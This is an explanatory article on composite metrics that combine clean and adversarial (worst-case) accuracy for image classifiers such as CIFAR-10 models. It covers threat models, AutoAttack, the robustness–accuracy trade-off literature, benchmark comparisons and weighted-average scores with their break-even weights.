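# Composite robustness metrics: combining clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy in one score

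## Clean accuracy, worst-case accuracy and the gap between them

A composite robustness metric is a single number that combines how often a machine-learning model is right on ordinary inputs with how often it stays right when an adversary alters those inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually report the two measurements side by side. Combining them through a weighted average, a harmonic or geometric mean, or a ratio allows all models to be ranked in a single list. We begin with image classification because both measurements have exact definitions there.

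An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the figures below, has ten labels (airplane, cat, truck and so on) and 10,000 test pictures. Each is a 32 by 32 pixel colour picture, represented as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, three per pixel.

Small changes to those numbers can change the model's label. An adversarial alteration makes the model answer wrongly although a person would still give the picture its original label. Any precise claim about such alterations requires a threat model, which states the changes the adversary may make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) attaches to each input a set of allowed perturbations, which "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". In the most common threat model for CIFAR-10, the adversary may raise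 or lower each of the 3,072 numbers by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. They call it an ℓ∞ budget, meaning that it limits the largest single change but lets the adversary alter every pixel at once.

The size of the budget affects whether the original label stays correct, as well as how difficult the task is. If the adversary could repaint a cat as a truck, a model that answered "truck" would be right. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore use budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. They also assume that the attacker knows the model completely. They acknowledge that resistance to such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since the threat model excludes other changes, such as rotating the picture or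 shifting its colour balance.

### The two accuracies

Take a classifier f, test inputs x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, and a set Δ of allowed alterations δ. Clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R are then

C = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n

R = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in Δ) / n

An input counts towards R only if the model gets it right under every allowed alteration, so R is also called worst-case accuracy. The robustness gap G is clean accuracy C minus R.

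R cannot exceed C when both are measured on the same inputs. A budget of "at most 8" includes a change of zero, so the unaltered picture is one of the allowed alterations, and a model that classifies a picture correctly under all of them must also classify the original correctly. If C is measured on the full test set and R on a sample of a thousand pictures to save computing time, R can exceed C by chance. The limit also applies only to worst-case accuracy. RobustBench has separate leaderboards for common corruptions such as blur and noise, where the score is an average over corrupted pictures with no adversary choosing among them, so that score could exceed C.

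R also cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every alteration that a smaller one allows. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network at five budgets: 94.19% with no alteration, 88.98% at 1/255, 82.62% at 2/255, 69.40% at 4/255 and 48.27% at 8/255. The drop can be far steeper. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey-scale clothing pictures, to withstand changes of up to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Its accuracy was 72.98% at that budget and 8.35% at 0.2. R and any composite built on it are therefore close to meaningless unless the threat model is stated.

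Croce and colleagues note that calculating R exactly is intractable in general. Even if each number in a picture could take only whole values, at most 17 of them, there would be far too many possible alterations to try. In practice, researchers run attacks, which give an upper bound on R, or construct proofs, which give a lower bound. Most published robust accuracies, including the figures in this section, are upper bounds from attacks.

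The standard attack is AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its leaderboard. It runs four attacks in sequence. The first two follow the gradient of the model's error with respect to the pixels. They use different measures of error, and both adjust their step sizes automatically. The third looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method, which works without access to the model's internals. Each attack runs only on the pictures that the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, and a picture counts as robust if the model labels it correctly under all four. The top entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Croce and colleagues reproduce had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 66.58%, a gap of 25.65 points.

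Ordinary training produces nothing like this. Durgule's conventionally trained network got 91.61% of the clothing pictures right when unaltered and none of the 10,000 right under attack at either budget. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the model fail. Mądry and colleagues set it out as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

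Here θ is the network's parameters and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The inner part searches for the most damaging alteration of each training picture, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the damage. The search uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it. The trained network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 45.8% after a 20-step attack at 8/255, a gap of 41.5 points.

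### What the gap counts

The gap is more than a subtraction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper that introduced a training method called TRADES, show that it measures something about where the data lie. They work with two labels, −1 and +1, and a classifier that computes a score f(x) and answers with its sign. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary. They then define three kinds of error:

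- natural error, the share of inputs on the wrong side of the boundary (this is clean error, 1 − C);
- robust error, the share of inputs that are wrong under at least one allowed alteration (1 − R);
- boundary error, the share of inputs that are on the right side but within reach of the boundary.

Consider any input that contributes to robust error. Either it was wrong before anyone altered it, or it was right and some allowed alteration carries it across the boundary. No input belongs to both groups, so the shares add up:

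robust error = natural error + boundary error

Substituting the accuracies gives 1 − R = (1 − C) + boundary error, so boundary error = C − R = G. The same holds with ten labels, provided boundary error means the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when unaltered but incorrectly under some allowed alteration.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels eight of ten unaltered test pictures, and an adversary can alter three of those eight so that the classifier mislabels them.

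| Pictures | Unaltered | Under the worst allowed alteration | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | 50% |
| 6 to 8 | right | wrong | 30% |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | 20% |

Clean accuracy is 80%, robust accuracy is 50%, and the gap is 30 points. Robust error is 50%, the sum of 20% natural error and 30% boundary error. There can be no fourth row for images classified wrongly when unaltered but correctly in the worst case, because the unaltered image is one of the cases considered.

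A classifier can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate. The adversary may move a point by up to ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has C = 100%, but the adversary can move any point into a stripe with the opposite label, so R = 0% and the gap is 100 points. A classifier that labels every input "positive" has C = 50% and R = 50%. Its gap is zero because moving a point never changes the label it gives.

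### Two denominators under similar names

R is a share of all the test inputs. Some researchers instead use only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, because they don't credit the attack with errors the model had already made. In the example, five of the eight initially correct pictures survive the attack, so this second measure, R/C, is 62.5%, which is 12.5 points higher than R for the same model and attack.

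The names do little to distinguish these measures. The HEART library's *Evaluation Metrics*, documentation for software that tests models against attacks, calls accuracy on all samples after an attack "robust" performance and accuracy on the initially correct samples "adversarial" performance. But Durgule uses both "adversarial accuracy" and "robust accuracy" for the first quantity. In *Robust ART*, a benchmark of network designs on the large ImageNet dataset, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) report "adversarial robustness", which they describe as 1 minus the attack success rate. Their formula puts only initially correct pictures in the denominator, so this too is R/C. Their worst-case version has the same denominator but counts a picture as a success only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack in a set.

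| Source | Name of the measure | Divides by | Value for the ten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | robust accuracy | all inputs | 50% |
| Durgule | robust or adversarial accuracy | all inputs | 50% |
| HEART library | robust performance | all inputs | 50% |
| HEART library | adversarial performance | initially correct inputs | 62.5% |
| Tang and colleagues | adversarial robustness | initially correct inputs | 62.5% |

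Multiplying R/C by the clean accuracy C gives R, so converting between the two requires knowing C. Mądry and colleagues' R of 45.8%, for instance, corresponds to an R/C of 52.5%. Confusing the two is harder to spot in a composite score because the score doesn't show its components. For the ten pictures, the plain average of C and R is 65%, but mistakenly using R/C in place of R gives 71.25%.

The HEART documentation suggests that clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy indicates robustness much as clean accuracy minus robust accuracy does. This seems wrong, or at least imprecise. In the example, the first difference is 17.5 points and the second is 30, and only the second corresponds to a count of pictures. For the classifier that always answers "positive", the first difference is 50% minus 100%, so the gap is negative.

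Counting only the pictures a model initially classifies correctly is sometimes useful. Durgule measured robust accuracy on the whole test set, then used 3,000 initially correct pictures per model to study at which step of an attack each picture is first misclassified. A picture that was already wrong before the attack has no such step, so including it would distort the statistics. Problems arise when someone puts two papers' percentages in one table without checking what each is a percentage of.

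### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Each model can be plotted as a point, with clean accuracy (C) on one axis and worst-case accuracy (R) on the other. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates make up the Pareto frontier.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, provide convenient points, because they trained 21 methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and no outside data, and averaged each over three runs. Three of them, with AutoAttack accuracy standing in for R:

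| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 84.80% | 38.33% |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% |
| PGD-AT-WA | 82.36% | 50.49% |

GAT dominates SSAT. Its lead in clean accuracy is only 0.30 points, which another set of runs might well reverse, but under attack it leads by almost 11. Neither GAT nor PGD-AT-WA dominates the other, because PGD-AT-WA is 1.34 points more accurate under attack but 2.74 points less accurate on ordinary pictures. Which is better depends on how often the user expects to meet an adversary and how much harm a failure would do.

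Only three of the 21 methods in the CIFAR-10 table are on this frontier: GAT, PGD-AT-WA and plain PGD-AT, which has the highest clean accuracy (85.35%) and an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.33%. Pan and Yao instead draw frontiers of AutoAttack accuracy against training time. GAT is not on their CIFAR-10 frontier because another method, LIET, trains faster and is more robust.

A composite score reduces the two accuracies to one number, so it orders or ties every pair of models, including those where neither dominates the other. It does this by setting how much each accuracy counts relative to the other. A plain average puts GAT ahead of PGD-AT-WA, 67.1 to 66.4, but if robust accuracy counts three times as heavily as clean accuracy, PGD-AT-WA leads, 58.5 to 58.1. Any score that rises whenever C or R rises respects dominance, so no such score could put one of the other 18 methods first. A ratio such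 as R/C may not respect dominance, because it falls as C rises.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack separately rather than as one score, because "the trade-off is inherently two-dimensional". It covers 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at a perturbation size of 8/255. They average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively.

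## How much clean accuracy robustness costs

The clean accuracy lost to robustness training is the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network minus that of a network trained to resist attacks. It can differ greatly from the robustness gap G, which compares two measurements of the same model. Mądry and colleagues' network has a gap of 41.5 points on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy of 87.3% is only 7.9 points below the 95.2% that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports for ordinary training.

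Nearly all published robust models are less accurate on clean inputs than comparable standard models, so a composite score can obscure a trade of one accuracy for the other. Researchers disagree about why this loss occurs. Some think the data can make it unavoidable, while others blame training methods or a shortage of training examples. The size of the loss also depends heavily on which standard model one picks for the comparison.

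### A problem with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial classification problem in which no classifier can do very well on both measures. Each input has a label y, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- one fairly reliable feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
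- d weak features, each following a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

Let p be 0.95, as in the paper's example, and let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 removes most of the noise, leaving a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on the average is therefore more accurate than one that relies on x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

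If an adversary can move every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, it can lower each weak feature of an input labelled +1 by 0.06, which moves the feature's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of x₁, which is always −1 or +1. So the classifier that uses the average has C = 99.9% and R = 0.1%, and the one that uses only x₁ has C = R = 95%.

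No cleverer combination of the features gets around this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

R ≤ pδ / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy can be at most 19δ, where δ is the clean error rate. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore reach at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can reach at most 19%.

Counting inputs shows where the limit comes from. Take 1,000 unaltered inputs labelled −1. In about 50 of them x₁ is misleading: it equals +1 although the weak features point to −1. Then take 1,000 inputs labelled +1 and let the adversary shift their weak features. In about 950 of these, x₁ equals +1 and the weak features point to −1, so nothing distinguishes them from the misleading 50. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can afford ten errors on the first thousand. It can therefore answer "+1" for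 at most ten of the 50, or one in five. It will then answer "+1" for one in five of the 950, which makes 190 correct answers out of 1,000, or 19%. (The other 50 altered inputs look like typical −1 inputs, so answering "+1" for them would use up the ten errors much faster.)

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so collecting more data would not help. The training method only determines the classifier's position on the curve. For a simple linear classifier and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives an accuracy of p on both. Clean accuracy falls because adversarial training discards features that are informative but easy to manipulate.

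### Whether real pictures behave this way

The proof assumes that the adversary's budget is large enough to make inputs from the two classes indistinguishable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in real datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For every training picture, they found the nearest picture with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart on the 0-to-1 scale, and the closest such pair of a test picture and a training picture is 0.220 apart. The usual budget of 8/255 is about 0.031, so it could turn two pictures into the same altered picture only if they were within about 0.062 of each other.

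MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet also passed this check after the researchers excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then prove that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every input under every change of up to r. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the class of cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a change of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the answer is still "cat". The proof works because changing the picture can't change any of these distances by more than the size of the change. This is a Lipschitz property, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes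 networks built to have it, for which one can calculate a certified accuracy.

The artificial problem has no such separation. Its first feature sometimes disagrees with the label and normal distributions are unbounded, so inputs with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close together. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

That seems too strong. Their measurements do weaken the idea that CIFAR-10 resembles the artificial problem, but the separation they found, 0.212, is fairly easy to meet. It equals 54 steps out of 255, and two pictures are that far apart if just one of their 3,072 numbers differs by 54. The classifier in the proof also needs access to every possible cat picture. A real training set contains only a sample, and a new cat picture may well be nearer to some truck in the sample than to any of the cats. Yang and colleagues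 accept that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the distribution behind a dataset, but they argue that any close pairs are rare enough not to turn up in the test sets.

Their training experiments show more about where accuracy is lost. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network got 99.8% of its training pictures right when they were unaltered and about 93% right under a ten-step PGD attack. On test pictures the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%, while an ordinarily trained network scored 93.8% on the unaltered test pictures. The adversarially trained network was evidently both accurate and robust on its training pictures, but this did not carry over to new ones.

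On the easier MNIST digits, robust training did not reduce clean accuracy. The larger of two networks reached 99.51% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 99.59% with Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method. With TRADES, its accuracy under attack was 98.73%.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to help it generalise. With TRADES in its most robust setting on CIFAR-10, dropout raised attack accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered attack accuracy by 0.4 points. All of these networks were still much less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered pictures. The experiment supports the view that poor generalisation causes some of the lost clean accuracy, but does not show that it causes all of it.

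### What more data recovers

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people are already accurate and robust classifiers, since the alterations are supposed to be too small for them to notice, and that a network with unlimited data should therefore be able to match them. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They point out that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. Even if a perfect classifier exists, a network that depends on those features will lose accuracy when adversarial training stops it from using them.

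Raghunathan and colleagues use a linear model to explain why a network can lose accuracy even when a perfect solution is available. In their model, the true rule makes no errors on original or altered inputs. There are three weights to learn and too few training examples to determine them, so training selects the smallest weights that fit the examples.

Suppose the true weights on the first two inputs are 1 and 0, and the only training example contains no information about either. Ordinary training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0, which is wrong by 1 for the first and correct for the second. Now add a correctly labelled example that shows only that the two weights sum to 1. The smallest weights with that sum are 0.5 and 0.5, so the first weight gets closer to its true value and the second gets further away. If the first input has a variance of 1 in the test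 data and the second has a variance of 10, the squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, so adding correct information has made the model worse on ordinary inputs. With enough examples, the model would recover the true weights and the problem would disappear.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as they increased the number of labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite trend, in which adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. These findings could both be true. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues (2020), who show that against a weak adversary the loss in clean accuracy can first grow with the amount of data and then fall to zero, while against a strong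 adversary it remains. Min and colleagues tested this only in simulations, so it is only a possible explanation.

If a shortage of data is the problem, unlabelled pictures might help. In robust self-training, researchers train an ordinary network, use it to label a large collection of new pictures, and run adversarial training on the old and new pictures together. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for the linear model with unlimited unlabelled data, this removes the trade-off, with clean error no higher than under ordinary training and robust error equal to clean error. For CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 extra pictures and measured robustness with a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

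| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both accuracies rise, so the original networks had not reached a fixed limit. Measured against the first row, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training drops from 7.9 points to 3.4. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary network trained on the same extra pictures, which gives a loss of 4.6 points. Limited data thus explains a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but the experiment doesn't show whether still more data would remove the rest.

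The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the threat model. In a separate test, the adversary could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its size. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised accuracy under this attack from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Learning to ignore rotation seems to help on ordinary photographs too.

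### The cost across published models

Bunzel designed VanillaBench to measure how much clean accuracy models across the field lose in becoming robust. "Vanilla" is his term for ordinary training. The benchmark covers the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, in four tracks. Two tracks use CIFAR-10, one uses CIFAR-100 (100 labels), and one uses ImageNet (1,000 labels). Three tracks have an ℓ∞ budget. The fourth has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value).

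Bunzel subtracts the accuracy of an ordinary reference from each robust model's clean accuracy, so a negative number means a loss. Some references come from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that collects published results: the best entry, the median entry and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra training data. Another is the best ordinary model known by the year the robust model appeared. The last is an ordinarily trained network with the same architecture.

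| Track | Models | Best ordinary accuracy | Mean gap to best | Mean gap to median | Mean gap to same architecture | Exact architecture matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 99.50% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 99.50% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 96.08% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 91.00% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

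The average loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet is 18 points when robust models are compared with the best leaderboard entry, and half that when they are compared with standard models of the same architecture. The best entry is usually a stronger network than the ones researchers use for adversarial training, and it may have been trained on many extra images, so part of the 18-point gap has nothing to do with robustness. That gap is still the relevant figure for a company that could deploy either model. The same-architecture comparison is better for judging whether robustness itself reduces accuracy, because it removes at least the difference in network design.

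Matching by year changes the averages by at most 0.12 points, because the best ordinary results had been achieved by 2020 on the CIFAR datasets and by 2022 on ImageNet.

The same-architecture figures are also imperfect. Bunzel found a reference for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of those references are proxies, meaning results for a related network. Many of the strongest CIFAR models use the very large WideResNet-70-16. He had no published accuracy for that network with ordinary training, so he used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The larger network would probably do better than that, so the proxy probably understates the loss of clean accuracy. On the ℓ2 track, the most robust model has a clean accuracy 0.17 points above its proxy.

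On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go the other way and is much larger. Bunzel puts the most robust model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the WideResNet-40-8 figure for CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, from the same family, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100 with ordinary training, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average difference of −17.47 points therefore looks overstated. The average for exact matches is −13.96, but only ten of the 38 models have one.

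All 30 ImageNet references are exact matches. Bunzel used the accuracies that the networks reached with their original published training recipes, but improved recipes exist and would raise the reference accuracies and widen the gap. One ImageNet model beats its reference by 0.39 points, but it might not beat a more recently trained network.

The leaders on each track do better than these averages. All four use *MeanSparse*, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training.

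| Track | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | −5.90 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −3.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −20.95 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −12.20 |

On every track the most robust model has a higher clean accuracy than the average robust model. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the difference is about six points, and the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy. Models near the top of a robustness leaderboard tend to be better on both measures, probably because larger networks, more data and better methods raise both. A trade-off between the two appears when researchers hold these fixed and change only how strongly training favors robustness. A composite score computed across a leaderboard will therefore mostly reflect resources and technique, and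 the weighting of C against R will matter mainly among models that are otherwise close.

Bunzel reports that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard does not include more recent methods.

### What newer training methods recover

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train two copies of the same network, one on ordinary pictures and the other on adversarial ones, rather than training one network on both at once. They keep a running average of the two networks' parameters and, after a warm-up period, regularly copy it back into both networks before training continues. The final model is the averaged network, which is no larger than either copy.

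Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training pictures close to the decision boundary, which they define as those whose predicted class an attack can change with a tenth of the normal budget. Altering these pictures less during training hardly affected robustness, and an appropriate reduction improved clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses smaller alterations for such pictures. It also adds a loss term to encourage smooth behaviour. The network's prediction for a blend of two altered versions of a picture should match the same blend of its predictions for the two unaltered versions.

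Neither paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison includes an ordinarily trained network, which is the omission Bunzel criticizes. His references provide approximate baselines of 93.02% clean accuracy for ResNet-18, a small standard network, and 96.0% for WideResNet-28-10. Training recipes differ between the sources, so the last column below is a rough guide.

| Method | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Points below ordinary training |
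|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, as run for *Generalist++* | ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 44.37% | 8.7 |
| Generalist | ResNet-18 | 89.09% | 46.07% | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training, as run for *Robust Alignment* | ResNet-18 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 10.1 |
| RAAT | ResNet-18 | 83.69% | 47.94% | 9.3 |
| Adversarial training, as run for *Robust Alignment* | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | 8.5 |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.54% | 51.76% | 8.5 |

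Generalist recovers more than half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training and is slightly more robust. On a larger network, WideResNet-32-10, it raises clean accuracy from 87.32% to 91.03% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.11% to 52.91%. Some competing methods in the same comparison are more robust than Generalist, though. One reaches 48.32% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18, with a clean accuracy of 82.00%.

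The gains from RAAT are smaller. On WideResNet-28-10, its clean accuracy is 0.05 points higher, well within the variation between its three training runs. Wang, Ye and colleagues also combined RAAT with ReBAT, a stronger existing method, on a PreActResNet-18 network. The combination reaches 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% worst-case accuracy, compared with 82.09% and 50.72% for ReBAT alone.

The two ResNet-18 rows for plain adversarial training cover the same method, network, dataset and budget, yet the two groups' figures differ by 1.4 points in clean accuracy and 2.4 points under AutoAttack. Both differences are larger than RAAT's improvement on that network. Comparisons within one paper are therefore safer than comparisons between papers, and small differences in a composite score also call for caution. At face value, RAAT is 1.9 points more accurate than Generalist under AutoAttack on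 ResNet-18, but 5.4 points less accurate on clean images.

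## Weighted averages and where the weights come from

The simplest composite score is a weighted average of clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R. Its one adjustable number is the robustness weight w, between 0 and 1:

S = (1 − w)C + wR

With w = 0 the score is clean accuracy, with w = 1 it is worst-case accuracy, and with w = 0.5 it is the plain average. Because R equals C minus the robustness gap G, the formula simplifies to

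S = C − wG

This form shows how much each kind of error lowers the score. The model loses a full point for a picture it gets wrong when unaltered, because that picture counts toward neither C nor R. It loses w points for a picture it gets wrong only after an adversary alters it. The ten-picture example has two errors of the first kind and three of the second. At w = 0.5 the model loses 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 points out of ten and scores 65%. At w = 0.1 it loses 2.3 points and scores 77%.

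A weight above 0.5 makes a percentage point of R worth more than a percentage point of C. At w = 0.75, one point of R is worth three points of C. At any weight below 1, a clean error still lowers the score more than an error that occurs only in the worst case, because every clean error also lowers R.

### The weight as a share of attacked inputs

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, gave w a concrete meaning. They worked on road signs, and their system supplements a sign classifier with simpler detectors and logical rules, such as "a stop sign is an octagon". The system receives a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs without knowing which is which. If a share π of the inputs is adversarial, then

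weighted robust accuracy = (1 − π) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + π × accuracy on adversarial inputs

This is the linear composite with w = π, and it predicts the share of all inputs that the model gets right. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has C = 87.3% and R = 45.8%. If adversaries attack 100 of every 1,000 pictures, the network gets about 786 of the other 900 right and 46 of the attacked 100, for a total of 832, or 83.2%.

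The prediction assumes, among other things, that attacks fall at random. An adversary who could choose which 100 pictures to alter would pick them from the about 415 that the network gets right but would get wrong under attack. Accuracy would then fall by the full ten points, to 77.3%. In general, an adversary who chooses his targets lowers accuracy to C − w or R, whichever is higher, while random attacks lower it only to C − wG.

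The formula also assumes that every attack is as strong as the threat model allows and that all errors are equally harmful. If many attackers use weaker methods, the model's accuracy in use will be higher than its score.

Gürel and colleagues use the measure mainly for proofs, because a single number lets them state exactly when their system improves on the classifier alone. In one case, the classifier gets every ordinary input right and every adversarial input wrong, so its weighted robust accuracy equals the share of ordinary inputs. They add n detectors for features that imply the sign and n for features that the sign must have. If each detector fires correctly with probability α and wrongly with probability ε, the combined accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²). With n = 10, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, this bound is 99.3%. The result requires the detectors to make independent errors and to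 work as well under attack as otherwise. An adversary who could fool several detectors at once would violate these conditions.

### Equal weights in practice

*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) applies Gürel and colleagues' measure to image classifiers. Its method, B-MTARD, trains a small network to imitate two larger ones, one accurate on ordinary images and the other robust. Zhao and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 because they considered accuracy and robustness "equally important". They also used the measure to choose which saved version of each network to report.

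The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results for MobileNet-v2, a compact network, under AutoAttack at 8/255. RSLAD, an earlier method, uses only a robust teacher.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Weighted robust accuracy, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.35% | 0% | 46.68% |
| Adversarial | 83.87% | 43.43% | 63.65% |
| RSLAD | 83.20% | 50.23% | 66.72% |
| B-MTARD | 89.09% | 44.58% | 66.84% |

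On CIFAR-10, the undefended network scores 46.68% despite misclassifying every attacked picture, because half of its clean accuracy counts toward the score. It is still far behind the defended networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the undefended MobileNet-v2 scores 31.05%, ahead of the TRADES network (28.32%) and another robustly trained network (30.47%).

This ranking is correct if adversaries attack half of the inputs, since the undefended network would then get more pictures right overall. But Zhao and colleagues chose 0.5 to express importance and give no estimate of how often attacks occur. A reader who wants the score to reward balance will find the result odd, and *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) prefers the harmonic mean for roughly this reason. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*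 (2026) avoids the choice by reporting clean accuracy and accuracy under two attacks separately.

### The break-even weight

Suppose model A has the higher clean accuracy, by ΔC, and model B has the higher robust accuracy, by ΔR. Their scores are equal when A's advantage on ordinary inputs offsets B's advantage on attacked ones:

(1 − w)ΔC = wΔR

Solving for w gives the break-even weight:

w* = ΔC / (ΔC + ΔR)

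Model A scores higher than model B only when w is below w*. For Zhao and colleagues' ordinary and adversarially trained networks, ΔC is 93.35 − 83.87 = 9.48 and ΔR is 43.43, so w* = 9.48 / 52.91, or about 0.18. If adversaries attack fewer than about 18% of inputs, the ordinary network is right more often.

| Share of inputs attacked | Ordinary network right | Adversarially trained network right |
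|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.4% | 83.5% |
| 10% | 84.0% | 79.8% |
| 18% | 76.5% | 76.6% |
| 30% | 65.3% | 71.7% |
| 50% | 46.7% | 63.7% |

Someone who can't say what w should be can still use the break-even weight, because it is often enough to know that attacks are much rarer, or much more common, than one input in five.

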